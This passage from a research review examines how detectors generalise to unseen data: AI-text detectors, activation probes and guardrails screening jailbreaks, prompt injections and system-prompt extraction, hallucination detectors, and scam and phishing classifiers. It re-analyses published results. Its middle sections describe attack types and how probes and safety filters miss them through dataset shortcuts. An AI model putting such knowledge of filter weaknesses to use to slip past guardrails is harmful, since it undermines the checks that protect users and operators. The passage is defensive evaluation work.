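Recall fell by twice as many percentage points as accuracy. Half of each test set is human-written, and this half stays the same when only the prompt or model changes. The false positive rate is therefore constant, and all of the lost accuracy comes from AI-written text that the classifier missed. When accuracy fell from 98% to between 80% and 89%, recall fell by 18 to 36 points.

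For each of 80 linguistic features, Xia and colleagues calculated a shift:

shift = (human − AI average in training) − (human − AI average in the test)

Suppose past-tense verbs make up 6% of the words in human texts, 3% in the training model's texts and 5% in a new model's. The shift is (6 − 3) − (6 − 5) = 2 points, so the new model's texts are harder to tell from human ones by this feature. The researchers then correlated the shifts with the detectors' accuracy. The table gives the strongest overall correlation for each kind of change, ignoring sign.

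| What changed | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | passive voice, 0.109 | present tense, 0.116 |
| Model | past tense, 0.416 | the pronoun "it", 0.385 |
| Domain | passive voice, 0.296 | passive voice, 0.287 |

Even the strongest of these correlations, 0.416, accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. For new domains, where the losses were largest, no feature remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

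Some correlations within a single model and domain were above 0.7. For example, accuracy on Llama's reviews closely followed the number of short sentences when the prompt changed. However, each of these correlations is the highest of 80, calculated from only 36 accuracy scores. With 80 unrelated features, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.4 by chance.

A correlation of this kind doesn't show that a detector uses the feature. Suppose Qwen uses fewer past-tense verbs than Llama and also prefers different adjectives. A detector that relied only on adjectives would fail on Llama's texts, and its failures would still correlate with past-tense use. With only seven models, three of them versions of Qwen, many such traits will vary together. Better evidence would come from changing only the verbs' tense and checking whether the detector's scores change. Xia and colleagues acknowledge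 that their correlations don't establish causes.

The method can also miss cues that matter. Because the shift has a sign, a feature can have zero correlation if transfer fails equally in both directions between two models. The distance that Nakajima and Mizuno used has no sign and covers the whole vocabulary, which may partly explain why it tracked failure more closely.

### The same cue read as human and as machine

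A general-purpose language model can also act as a detector and give reasons for its verdicts. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way, without fine-tuning them for detection or including labelled examples in the prompt. Every text source, including the detector's own output, is therefore unseen in this report's sense.

Each model generated 1,000 texts, then classified all 15,000 AI texts and 1,000 human ones. The table shows average recall, in percent, on texts from three generations of models.

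| Detectors | Texts from 2023 to early 2024 | Texts from 2024–25 | Texts from 2026 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 13.0 |
| 2024–25 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 51.9 | 36.5 |
| 2026 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 86.6 | 3.6 |

The middle generation of models caught more AI texts than the first, largely because it flagged more texts overall, including human ones. The 2026 models caught more AI texts and wrongly flagged fewer human ones, but they missed about twice as many texts written by models of their own generation as by models of the previous one. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average F1 score of 0.992. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) also found that the strongest prompted models now match trained detectors.

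Yuan and colleagues found that detectors were not reliably better at identifying texts from the model they were trained on than texts from other models of the same generation. Of the 15 detectors, four did significantly better on texts from the model they were trained on, three did significantly worse, and eight showed no significant difference.

The researchers examined the reasons given for 840 of the verdicts, partly with the help of another language model. For one GPT-3.5 text about medical malpractice, DeepSeek-V3 cited the text's detail and coherence as evidence of a human author, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited its predictable transitions and uniform tone as evidence of a machine. Both explanations were based on the text's orderly organisation.

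Mixtral, an older model from Mistral, mentioned coherence or transitions about as often when it correctly identified AI text (83.3% of explanations) as when it mistook AI text for human writing (85.6%). Mentions of structure were more closely tied to the verdict, appearing in 91.4% of GPT-4o's explanations for AI texts it identified but only 33.3% of those for AI texts it missed.

These explanations are limited evidence of how the detectors work because, as Yuan and colleagues caution, a model's justification may not reflect how it reached its verdict. The opposite readings of coherence show that knowing which cue an explanation names is not enough to predict the label, but they don't show that coherence caused either verdict.

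## Detecting malicious prompts from unseen datasets and attack types

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (language models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks) often use a classifier to screen incoming text for malicious prompts. These include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions that a third party plants in emails or other material the model reads) and attempts to extract secrets such as passwords.

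Researchers have mostly collected these attack types in separate datasets, each with its own sources and formats. A new attack type therefore tends to come with a new dataset, and either could make a classifier fail. Fomin (2026) measured the effect of both in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

### Probes as stand-ins for fine-tuned classifiers

Fomin's classifiers are linear probes. A probe is a classification head that takes a language model's activations, the numbers in one layer of the network at one token, and converts them into a probability that the prompt is malicious. Training a probe adjusts only the head's weights, while fine-tuning also changes the language model.

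In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with fine-tuned classifiers on a related task, detecting conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They trained both on the same synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. Their best probes, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had a higher average AUC than a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma model but a lower one than a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes that read only the last token consistently did poorly. Fomin's probes also read a single token, at the end of the user's message, so their performance may drop more on new datasets than a good fine-tuned classifier's would.

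### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 datasets into a collection of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged the smallest dataset into a similar one for most tests. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. The leave-one-dataset-out test, which Feger and colleagues also used for arguments, trains the classifier on all the datasets except the one used for testing.

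With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gap between these two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The two smallest models had the largest gaps.

These AUCs are less independent of thresholds than usual. A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the predictions for all held-out datasets. Each dataset's scores come from a different probe. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls, even if both rank their own prompts well.

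Accuracy on single datasets is easier to interpret. Six datasets have official test sets, which control for how hard each dataset is. The two accuracy columns come from partly different samples of prompts.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
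| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed attacks) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The probe scored about equally badly on Deepset and Qualifire when they were held out of training, but being held out explains much of the low score only for Qualifire. Even a probe trained on Deepset does poorly on it, though that result comes from only 116 test prompts.

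On Mosscap, accuracy is the same as recall, which fell by 20 points. On Enron, accuracy is one minus the false positive rate, which rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. If 5% of a system's inputs were malicious, these two changes together would reduce a classifier's precision from 87% to 19%.

Part of the loss comes from the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the F1 score on all held-out prompts from 0.793 to 0.848. But the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and a developer couldn't know which to use for a dataset that doesn't exist yet. Results also depended on the language model in ways that are hard to predict. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in the outputs of an agent's tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

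### Datasets with only one label

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. These 11 datasets contain 61% of the prompts. Any feature that identifies one of them also predicts the label, so a classifier can learn that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless without learning anything about attacks.

A classifier could do well under cross-validation just by recognising which dataset each prompt came from. Suppose it identified every prompt's source correctly, used no other information, and scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that source. Based on the published dataset sizes, it would classify 90% of prompts correctly and have an AUC of 0.97, but it would have no basis for scoring prompts from a new dataset.

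Datasets with both labels allow a check on this explanation. Half of the prompts in Jayavibhav are malicious, so a probe that only recognised the dataset would do no better than guessing. The probe scored 94.5% when Jayavibhav was in its training data, so it must have used something else. Fomin found that accuracy on five mixed datasets was on average 12.5 points lower on held-out data than under cross-validation. (This average leaves out BIPIA, a dataset of injections in emails, tables and code, because 95% of its prompts are malicious.) Single-label datasets therefore can't account for the whole gap.

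A probe trained on a mixed dataset could learn shortcuts, for instance if the dataset's attacks and harmless prompts have different formats. It could also learn useful facts about those attacks, or how the dataset's annotators distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones. The 12.5-point gap doesn't show which of these matters most. Single-label datasets may also contribute to the gap indirectly, since a cue learned from them can mislead the probe on a new mixed dataset.

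### The retention score

Fomin looked for shortcuts by examining which features the probes relied on. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one is part of many unrelated patterns. Fomin therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play or chemistry.

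Fomin trained a probe on these features and recorded the weight w of each one. Repeating this with each dataset i held out gives a series of new weights, w₋ᵢ. The feature's retention score is the smallest ratio of a new weight to the full one:

r = min over datasets i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

An invented example with three datasets shows how this works:

| Feature | Full weight | Without emails | Without password attempts | Without role-play | Retention |
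|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.15 |

Feature A predicts whether a prompt is malicious almost equally well whichever dataset is left out. Feature B gets most of its weight from the password attempts. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. By this definition, only B is a shortcut.

Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts by this definition for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%.

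A feature can also have a low retention score without being superficial. Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction prompts. A feature that correctly recognised attempts to obtain a secret would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, because few of the remaining prompts contain such attempts. The score can't distinguish this feature from one that recognises Mosscap's standard wording.

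Removing all 14 shortcut features only lowered the average AUC on held-out mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried much the same information. So Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcut features cause the gap.

### Recognising the dataset

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 96.6% using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the original activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. This result shows that the information needed for a shortcut is easily available, but not that the malicious-prompt probes use it.

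Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets and removed them before training the probe. The probe's accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy should have risen if the probe had used the directions only as shortcuts. The effects on individual datasets were large and mixed, with a gain of 21 points on LLMail, a dataset of email attacks, and a loss of 34 on InjecAgent. The directions that distinguish the datasets also seem to carry some information about the attacks, so deleting them removes useful evidence along with the shortcut.

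Six other standard remedies did little better. One trained the classifier to keep a second network from predicting which dataset a prompt came from, much as GetFair hides the group that a post is about. Others gave more weight to small datasets or balanced the classes. Deleting the shortcut features on Gemma gave the best result, a gain of 0.7 points.

### Changing the wording of the prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmless and one malicious dataset. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets, but they detected 0% to 43% of the prompts in two unseen malicious datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Rewriting prompts can test more directly whether a probe depends on surface cues.

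The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent, while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the malicious versions flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded some of the harmless prompts without changing their meaning, the probes flagged at most 17% of the reworded prompts. The probes had evidently relied heavily on the original phrasing to detect malice.

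Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the low recall. When the researchers asked three of the same language models whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. The probes had learned a rule that didn't use the models' ability to recognise harmful requests.

Classifiers trained on only one malicious dataset are especially likely to learn such shortcuts. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the training dataset, while Fomin's probe caught 91% after training on all the other datasets. Fomin's training data was more varied, but it also included HarmBench, which closely resembles AdvBench.

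### Adding harmless examples that share the cue

Developers can change the training data instead of the classifier, so that the shortcut stops working. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tried this with probes for detecting injections in an agent's tool outputs. In the standard test, a classifier could reach an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only position in the conversation and text lengths.

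The researchers added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same point in the same conversation without the injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's format. They also added attacks without the special formatting. The table gives the percentage of test cases the probes flagged, as medians over six language models. New applications are ones that were absent from training, such as banking or travel booking.

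| Test case | Familiar applications: standard data | Familiar applications: added examples | New applications: standard data | New applications: added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, no attack | 59 | 17 | 39 | 6 |
| Harmless notice in attack format | 95 | 11 | 81 | 10 |
| Attack without formatting | 97 | 96 | 89 | 58 |

False alarms fell sharply in both settings. A simple classifier based only on words also improved, flagging 4% of the harmless notices in familiar applications instead of 81%. In new applications, however, the probes missed many more unformatted attacks, largely because they were stricter about what they flagged. They still separated these attacks from harmless text better than the probes in common use, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.78.

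This remedy requires developers to know which cues are misleading, and it generalised only partly. The probes still flagged about half of the harmless notices in familiar applications when the researchers put those notices in two other attack formats.

### New attack types compared with new datasets

Fomin's appendix separates the effect of a new attack type from that of a new dataset. Its test excludes every dataset in a category from the probe's training data, while the leave-one-dataset-out test excludes only the dataset the probe has to classify. The table compares the probe's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B in the two tests.

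| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall, AUC fell by 8.4 points when the dataset was missing from the training data and by another 2.8 points when the rest of its category was missing too. Most of the loss therefore occurred when the training data still contained other examples of the category.

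Harmful requests are the exception because the category consists of AdvBench and HarmBench, and each had served as good training data for the other. The related datasets were much less useful for indirect injections, which are planted in material the model reads. Leaving those datasets out even raised recall on LLMail by 10 points. The small change for jailbreaks is weak evidence, because the category includes only two datasets and the probe had probably still seen jailbreaks in the mixed datasets.

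Recall also varies widely within categories, which the category averages don't show. When each dataset was held out of training, the probe detected 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. Mosscap makes up almost the whole password-extraction category, so holding it out also removed nearly every example of that attack type from training, but recall was still 79%.

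Some detectors for a narrow type of attack do much better. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to obtain a developer's hidden instructions. AdvGuard was trained with each of four attack families left out in turn, and its recall on the missing family averaged 99.98%, with no false positives. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, so the test couldn't reveal the kind of false alarms that Fomin found on Enron.

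*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a test of a familiar type of attack in unfamiliar text. A detector trained on Enron emails caught every attack in other text collections when the researchers cut the texts to 100 words. They had set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate on Enron, and the rate on the other collections was between 3.6% and 8.5%. Detectors thus don't always perform much worse on new datasets, at least when the attack stays much the same.

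### Detectors in use at matched false positive rates

Fomin also compared the probe on Llama-3.1-8B with three detectors that need no training by the user. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 are fine-tuned classifiers from Meta, and the third is a Llama model asked whether each prompt is safe. For each comparison, Fomin set the threshold so that the probe flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the other detector. The table gives recall in percent, and the probe was always tested on held-out datasets.

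| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Prompted Llama | 4.4% | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

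The probe outperformed Llama Guard and the prompted model on indirect injections, but Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many of these attacks as the probe at the same false positive rate. This contradicts Fomin's claim in the introduction that the probe outperformed all three. The probe's recall on these attacks fell from 60% to 21% when the permitted false positive rate dropped from 3% to 0.4%.

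The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unseen data, since Meta may have trained its detectors on some of these datasets. The detectors also have different purposes. Llama Guard is designed mainly to detect harmful content, so a planted instruction to forward an email may be outside its definition of unsafe. The prompted model's results depended heavily on its instructions. With four versions of the instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the version that caught the most also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

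*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) is a later study and a better test of fine-tuned classifiers. It evaluates 15 released detectors, nearly all small fine-tuned models, on BIPIA and on the tool outputs of two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The table gives recall in percent for four of the detectors at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
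|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |

Fine-tuned classifiers can still perform much worse on new datasets. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA but none of the attack texts in Liu's test. Its success on that test shows that it can detect new attack texts when they appear in contexts similar to those in its training data.

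In the τ-bench test, Liu planted 62 attack texts in the tool outputs, 53 of which were in PIGuard's training data as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. With only nine attacks in the second group, the difference means little, but training on an attack gave PIGuard no visible advantage. Horizon-Labs was trained on none of the 62 and caught them all. Liu attributes this to its training on injections in documents and tool outputs, which had the same general form as the test data.

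Formatting also caused false alarms. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 20% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs in one test, but only 6.7% after Liu removed the field names and left the values. Recall stayed at about 74%. Removing the field names didn't make PIGuard a good detector, because it still caught only 3% of the attacks when its threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate.

### Dataset cues in hallucination detection

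Detectors of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a language model) can benefit from a similar shortcut. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors that use a model's internal activations. One of the best, ReDeEP, had an AUC of 0.73 on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that people have checked for hallucinations.

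RAGTruth covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. In the test answers by Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 82% of the business descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with about 35% of the answers to the other tasks. The researchers therefore tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 54% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 12% of the rest. For a yes/no rule, AUC depends only on these two rates:

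AUC = (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.71

The rule nearly matches ReDeEP without looking at the answers. Within single tasks, where the rule is useless, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40, worse than guessing, for business descriptions. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations that detected the structured-data task perfectly. A detector that uses activations can therefore easily identify the task, though this doesn't prove that ReDeEP does.

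Dubanowska and colleagues then tested five detectors on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, after training or tuning them on RAGTruth. AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. For a simple linear probe, much of the poor performance came from the change of dataset, since the same kind of probe scored 0.69 after training on SQuAD. ReDeEP scored 0.52 whether it was tuned on RAGTruth or SQuAD, so the change of dataset does not explain its poor performance.

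Another detector, SAPLMA, had a recall of 100% on SQuAD, but its precision was only 26%. It had flagged virtually every answer.

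## Safety filters and fraud detectors tested on a type left out of training

Safety filters, also called guardrails, block harmful content in users' prompts to a chatbot and in its answers. Developers train them on examples of known types of harm, such as violence or privacy violations. In most of the tests on malicious prompts, each new attack type came from a new dataset. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, instead removed types of harm from a single dataset, so the sources and labelling rules stayed the same.

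### Four types of harm left out

The safety filter LEG is a small DeBERTa model with two outputs. One classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe, and the other marks the words that make it unsafe. Its training data is WildGuardMix, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built in *WildGuard* to cover 13 types of harm. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and Rao and colleagues had many of them, both harmful and harmless, rewritten as jailbreaks so that jailbreak style alone doesn't reveal the label.

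Islam and Surdeanu picked four types at random, removed every example of them from the training data and trained a new filter. They compared it with a filter trained on the full dataset. The table gives the filters' F1 scores in percent, followed by the number of harmful prompts each filter must have caught to get those scores.

| Type | Harmful test prompts | F1, type in training | F1, type left out | Caught, type in training | Caught, type left out |
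|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 31 | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 | 14 |
| Disinformation campaigns | 44 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 | 43 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 60 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 | 48 |
| Violence and physical harm | 40 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 39 | 40 |

WildGuardMix doesn't sort its harmless test prompts by type, so the score for a type appears to cover harmful prompts only. With no harmless prompts there can be no false alarms, and precision is always 1. Recall then follows from F1 alone:

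r = F1 / (2 − F1)

All eight scores correspond to whole numbers of prompts under this formula, so the formula is almost certainly right. The 62.2% on copyright is an F1 score, though Islam and Surdeanu call it "accuracy", which on harmful prompts alone would equal recall. The actual recall on copyright is only 45%, down from 77%.

Both filters caught 131 of the 144 prompts from the other three types. This is some of the clearest evidence that a fine-tuned classifier can detect a type missing from its training data.

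The test doesn't show whether the filter also flagged harmless prompts about violence or fraud. The researchers measured false alarms on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as "how to kill a Python process?". The filter trained on all types flagged 5.6% of the harmless prompts, but they report no such figure for the filter trained without the four types. A surge in false alarms seems unlikely, though untested, because removing harmful examples would normally make a classifier flag less.

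Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learned what makes a prompt unsafe instead of memorising words specific to each topic. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the missing types share cues with types that stayed in training. For instance, they removed disinformation campaigns but kept a similar WildGuardMix type called "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation".

### Why copyright may be different

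Copyright infringement doesn't closely resemble any of the other types of harm. Training examples of threats, cyberattacks and hate speech contain a lot of hostile intent and violent language, but a request that infringes copyright can be polite. Asking for the full text of a novel is harmless if the novel dates from 1850, but probably not if it came out last year. Telling these requests apart requires knowledge of the book and of copyright rules, which a filter doesn't get from training on the other types of harm.

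LEG's second output, which marks the unsafe words in a prompt, gives some support to this explanation. Even with copyright prompts in the training data, its F1 was 48% on copyright prompts and at least 68% on every other type. Copyright prompts may contain few words that look unsafe. They were also harder to classify overall, since the control missed 23% of them.

The way the researchers removed the types may have worsened the filter's results. If only the harmful prompts have a type, the harmless prompts about copyright presumably stayed in the training data. The filter could then have learned that mentions of books or songs signal a harmless prompt. The same could have happened with violence, but harmful prompts of other types that contain violent language would have counteracted it.

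Copyright is also rare in some real training sets. The prompts used to train *BingoGuard* (2025), another safety filter, include 2,236 about violent crime and 12 about intellectual property.

LEG only had to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Recognising that an unsafe prompt belongs to a new type is a separate task, similar to rejecting a request with an unknown intent. *ProGuard* (2025) tested this by removing half of the categories from lists of harms and testing whether models could identify if unsafe content fell under one of the remaining categories, which most of them did poorly.

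### Scam websites of five new types

There is some evidence that fine-tuning is a disadvantage on new types of scam. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, compared a fine-tuned classifier based on BERT with nine language models that they had not fine-tuned. The nine models generalised better to unseen scams.

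Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, report much better results from a fine-tuned system of the same name, but it investigates a website before giving a verdict rather than only classifying text. It has two fine-tuned models with 4 billion parameters each. The Investigator plans the investigation, interprets the findings and writes a report. The Decider answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions, including whether the site is a scam.

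The evidence comes from three tools that involve no training on scams. One retrieves web pages, another clicks buttons and fills in forms, and the third searches the web. In one investigation, a larger model with the same tools checked a supposed trading platform's company number against the official register and found that it belonged to an online retailer. This kind of check works whatever type of scam the site is running.

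The larger model, Mentor, has 27 billion parameters and was not fine-tuned. Kaur and colleagues had it investigate websites covering seven types of scam, kept the 1,746 investigations that reached the right verdict, and trained both small models on them. They then tested ReDence on new websites covering those seven types and five that were not in the training data: bank impersonation, government impersonation, travel, home improvement and fake invoices.

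F1 was 0.97 on the whole test set and 0.96 on the five new types. Recall was 0.98 on both.

| Types of scam | Scam sites missed | Harmless sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven types in training | 22 of 1,243 (1.8%) | 33 of 1,181 (2.8%) |
| Five new types | 9 of 308 (2.9%) | 14 of 319 (4.4%) |

By these counts, recall on the new types is 0.97, slightly below the published figure. Both error rates are a little higher on new types, but the differences are small and could be due to chance. The researchers didn't train a version on the five new types as a control, but Mentor scored 0.82 on both the whole test set and the new types, so the new types were probably not unusually easy.

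ReDence missed 5 of 34 government impersonation sites and 4 of 61 travel sites, but none of the 213 sites of the other three new types. The missed government sites showed different content depending on the visitor's location, so ReDence received only harmless pages. It also missed nine job scams, a type included in its training data, because they revealed the fraud only after moving applicants to WhatsApp or Telegram. Training on more types of scam would probably not have prevented these misses, because ReDence couldn't reach the evidence it needed.

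Some false alarms came from surface cues. ReDence flagged 14 genuine online shops that had recently registered domains, few reviews and short business histories. These cues may also help it catch new types of scam.

The result is also weak evidence about ordinary text classifiers because the prompt defines 31 types of scam, including the new types missing from the training examples. Kaur and colleagues didn't test the small models without fine-tuning or without the tools, so it's unclear how much each contributed. For comparison, BeyondPhish, which uses a fixed list of features and was built to detect fraudulent shopping sites, caught 82% of online purchase scams, 44% of job scams and 18% of sweepstakes scams.

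The researchers also ran ReDence on 552,809 live websites in October 2026. It flagged 4,054, and they confirmed 4,042 as scams, a precision of 99.7%. Of the confirmed scams, 1,512 belonged to ten types absent from training. At the false-alarm rate from the test, ReDence would have wrongly flagged about 17,000 sites instead of 12. The harmless test sites offered products and services similar to those in the scams, which made them much harder to tell from scams than a typical website.

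Recall on the live websites is less certain. The researchers checked 2,000 of the sites that ReDence had not flagged and found one scam. Scaled up to all the unflagged sites, that is about 270 missed scams and a recall of 94%. Because this estimate is based on a single miss, the true recall could be anywhere from about 73% to nearly 100%.

### Nineteen filters in eight domains

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 released safety filters on a much wider range of harms. They collected more than 150 policies from eight domains, including finance, law and social media, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. Language models then wrote texts that broke each rule, along with harmless texts on the same subjects. The table gives recall in percent for four of the filters.

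| Filter | Online communities | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 3 billion parameters (IBM) | 86.7 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 | 90.0 |
| WildGuard | 88.3 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 50.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 52.2 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 7.5 | 69.8 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Performance also varies within a domain. On Instagram's rules, all the filters together had an average F1 of 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for misrepresenting one's identity. Kang and colleagues interpret such differences as a sign that developers have neglected some types of harm in training.

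They didn't control what the filters were trained on, so they couldn't test this. Azure's recall of zero on finance, for example, looks more like a difference in definition than a failure of recognition, because insider trading may not be among the harms it is meant to flag.

WildGuard's results are easier to interpret because Rao and colleagues published its training data, WildGuardMix, which Islam and Surdeanu also used. The data includes harms such as cyberattacks and fraud, but nothing close to the code domain, which covers insecure and biased programs. WildGuard caught 86% of the cybersecurity texts, 77% of the finance texts and 50% of the code texts. This fits the idea that filters do better on harms related to their training data, but code may also be harder, since none of the 19 filters caught more than 56% of the code texts.

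Llama Guard's F1 on misinformation under Instagram's rules rose from 0.05 in the first version to 0.69 in the fourth. On hate speech, F1 peaked at 0.78 in the third version and then fell to 0.73. Meta changed the underlying models as well as the training data, so new training examples may not explain the gains on misinformation.

On social media, the filters' precision averaged 0.701 and their recall 0.479. Kang and colleagues describe this gap as a bias towards avoiding false alarms, but half of the test texts were harmful, which inflates precision. A filter with exactly those scores would flag 20% of harmless texts. If only 5% of the texts it received were harmful, its precision would be about 11%.

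### Phishing emails and three language models

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) investigated why phishing detectors fail on unfamiliar emails. They used three collections: business emails and spam from the Enron corpus of the early 2000s, the more varied SpamAssassin collection, and a set of phishing emails from around 2020. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, once on Enron alone and once on all three collections. The table gives F1 scores averaged over spam and legitimate emails, weighted by class size.

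| Model | Enron test: no fine-tuning | Enron test: trained on Enron | Combined test: no fine-tuning | Combined test: trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The study publishes no measure of how far performance fell on emails from unfamiliar collections. Every fine-tuned model in the table was tested on emails from the collections it had trained on. The researchers write that they tested the Enron-only models on all three collections, but they publish no scores for the other two. They conclude that Llama fails to generalise, while Gemma generalises well if its training data is varied. However, Llama's drop from 0.78 to 0.66 compares two models on two different tests, both using familiar data.

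Some errors may have come from the format of the answers rather than a failure to recognise phishing. The models had to begin their answer with "SPAM" or "LEGIT", and any other answer counted as wrong. A version of Llama trained to reason before answering had a precision of 0.9994 but an accuracy of only 0.57. If it had always used one of the two labels, that many errors would have lowered its precision too, so most of its wrong answers were probably not valid labels.

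Some of the labels are also wrong. Bobe and colleagues used the Gemma model trained on all three collections to look for mistakes, and it confidently disagreed with 18% of the labels. They found real errors by hand, including a "Nigerian prince" scam labelled as legitimate. But if the model disagrees with 18% of the labels, its accuracy measured against them can be at most 82%, which is hard to reconcile with its 91% on the combined test.

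### Crediting words with SHAP

To find out which cues Gemma used, Bobe and colleagues turned to SHAP, a method that credits each word with part of a prediction. For word i in a text of n words, the credit is

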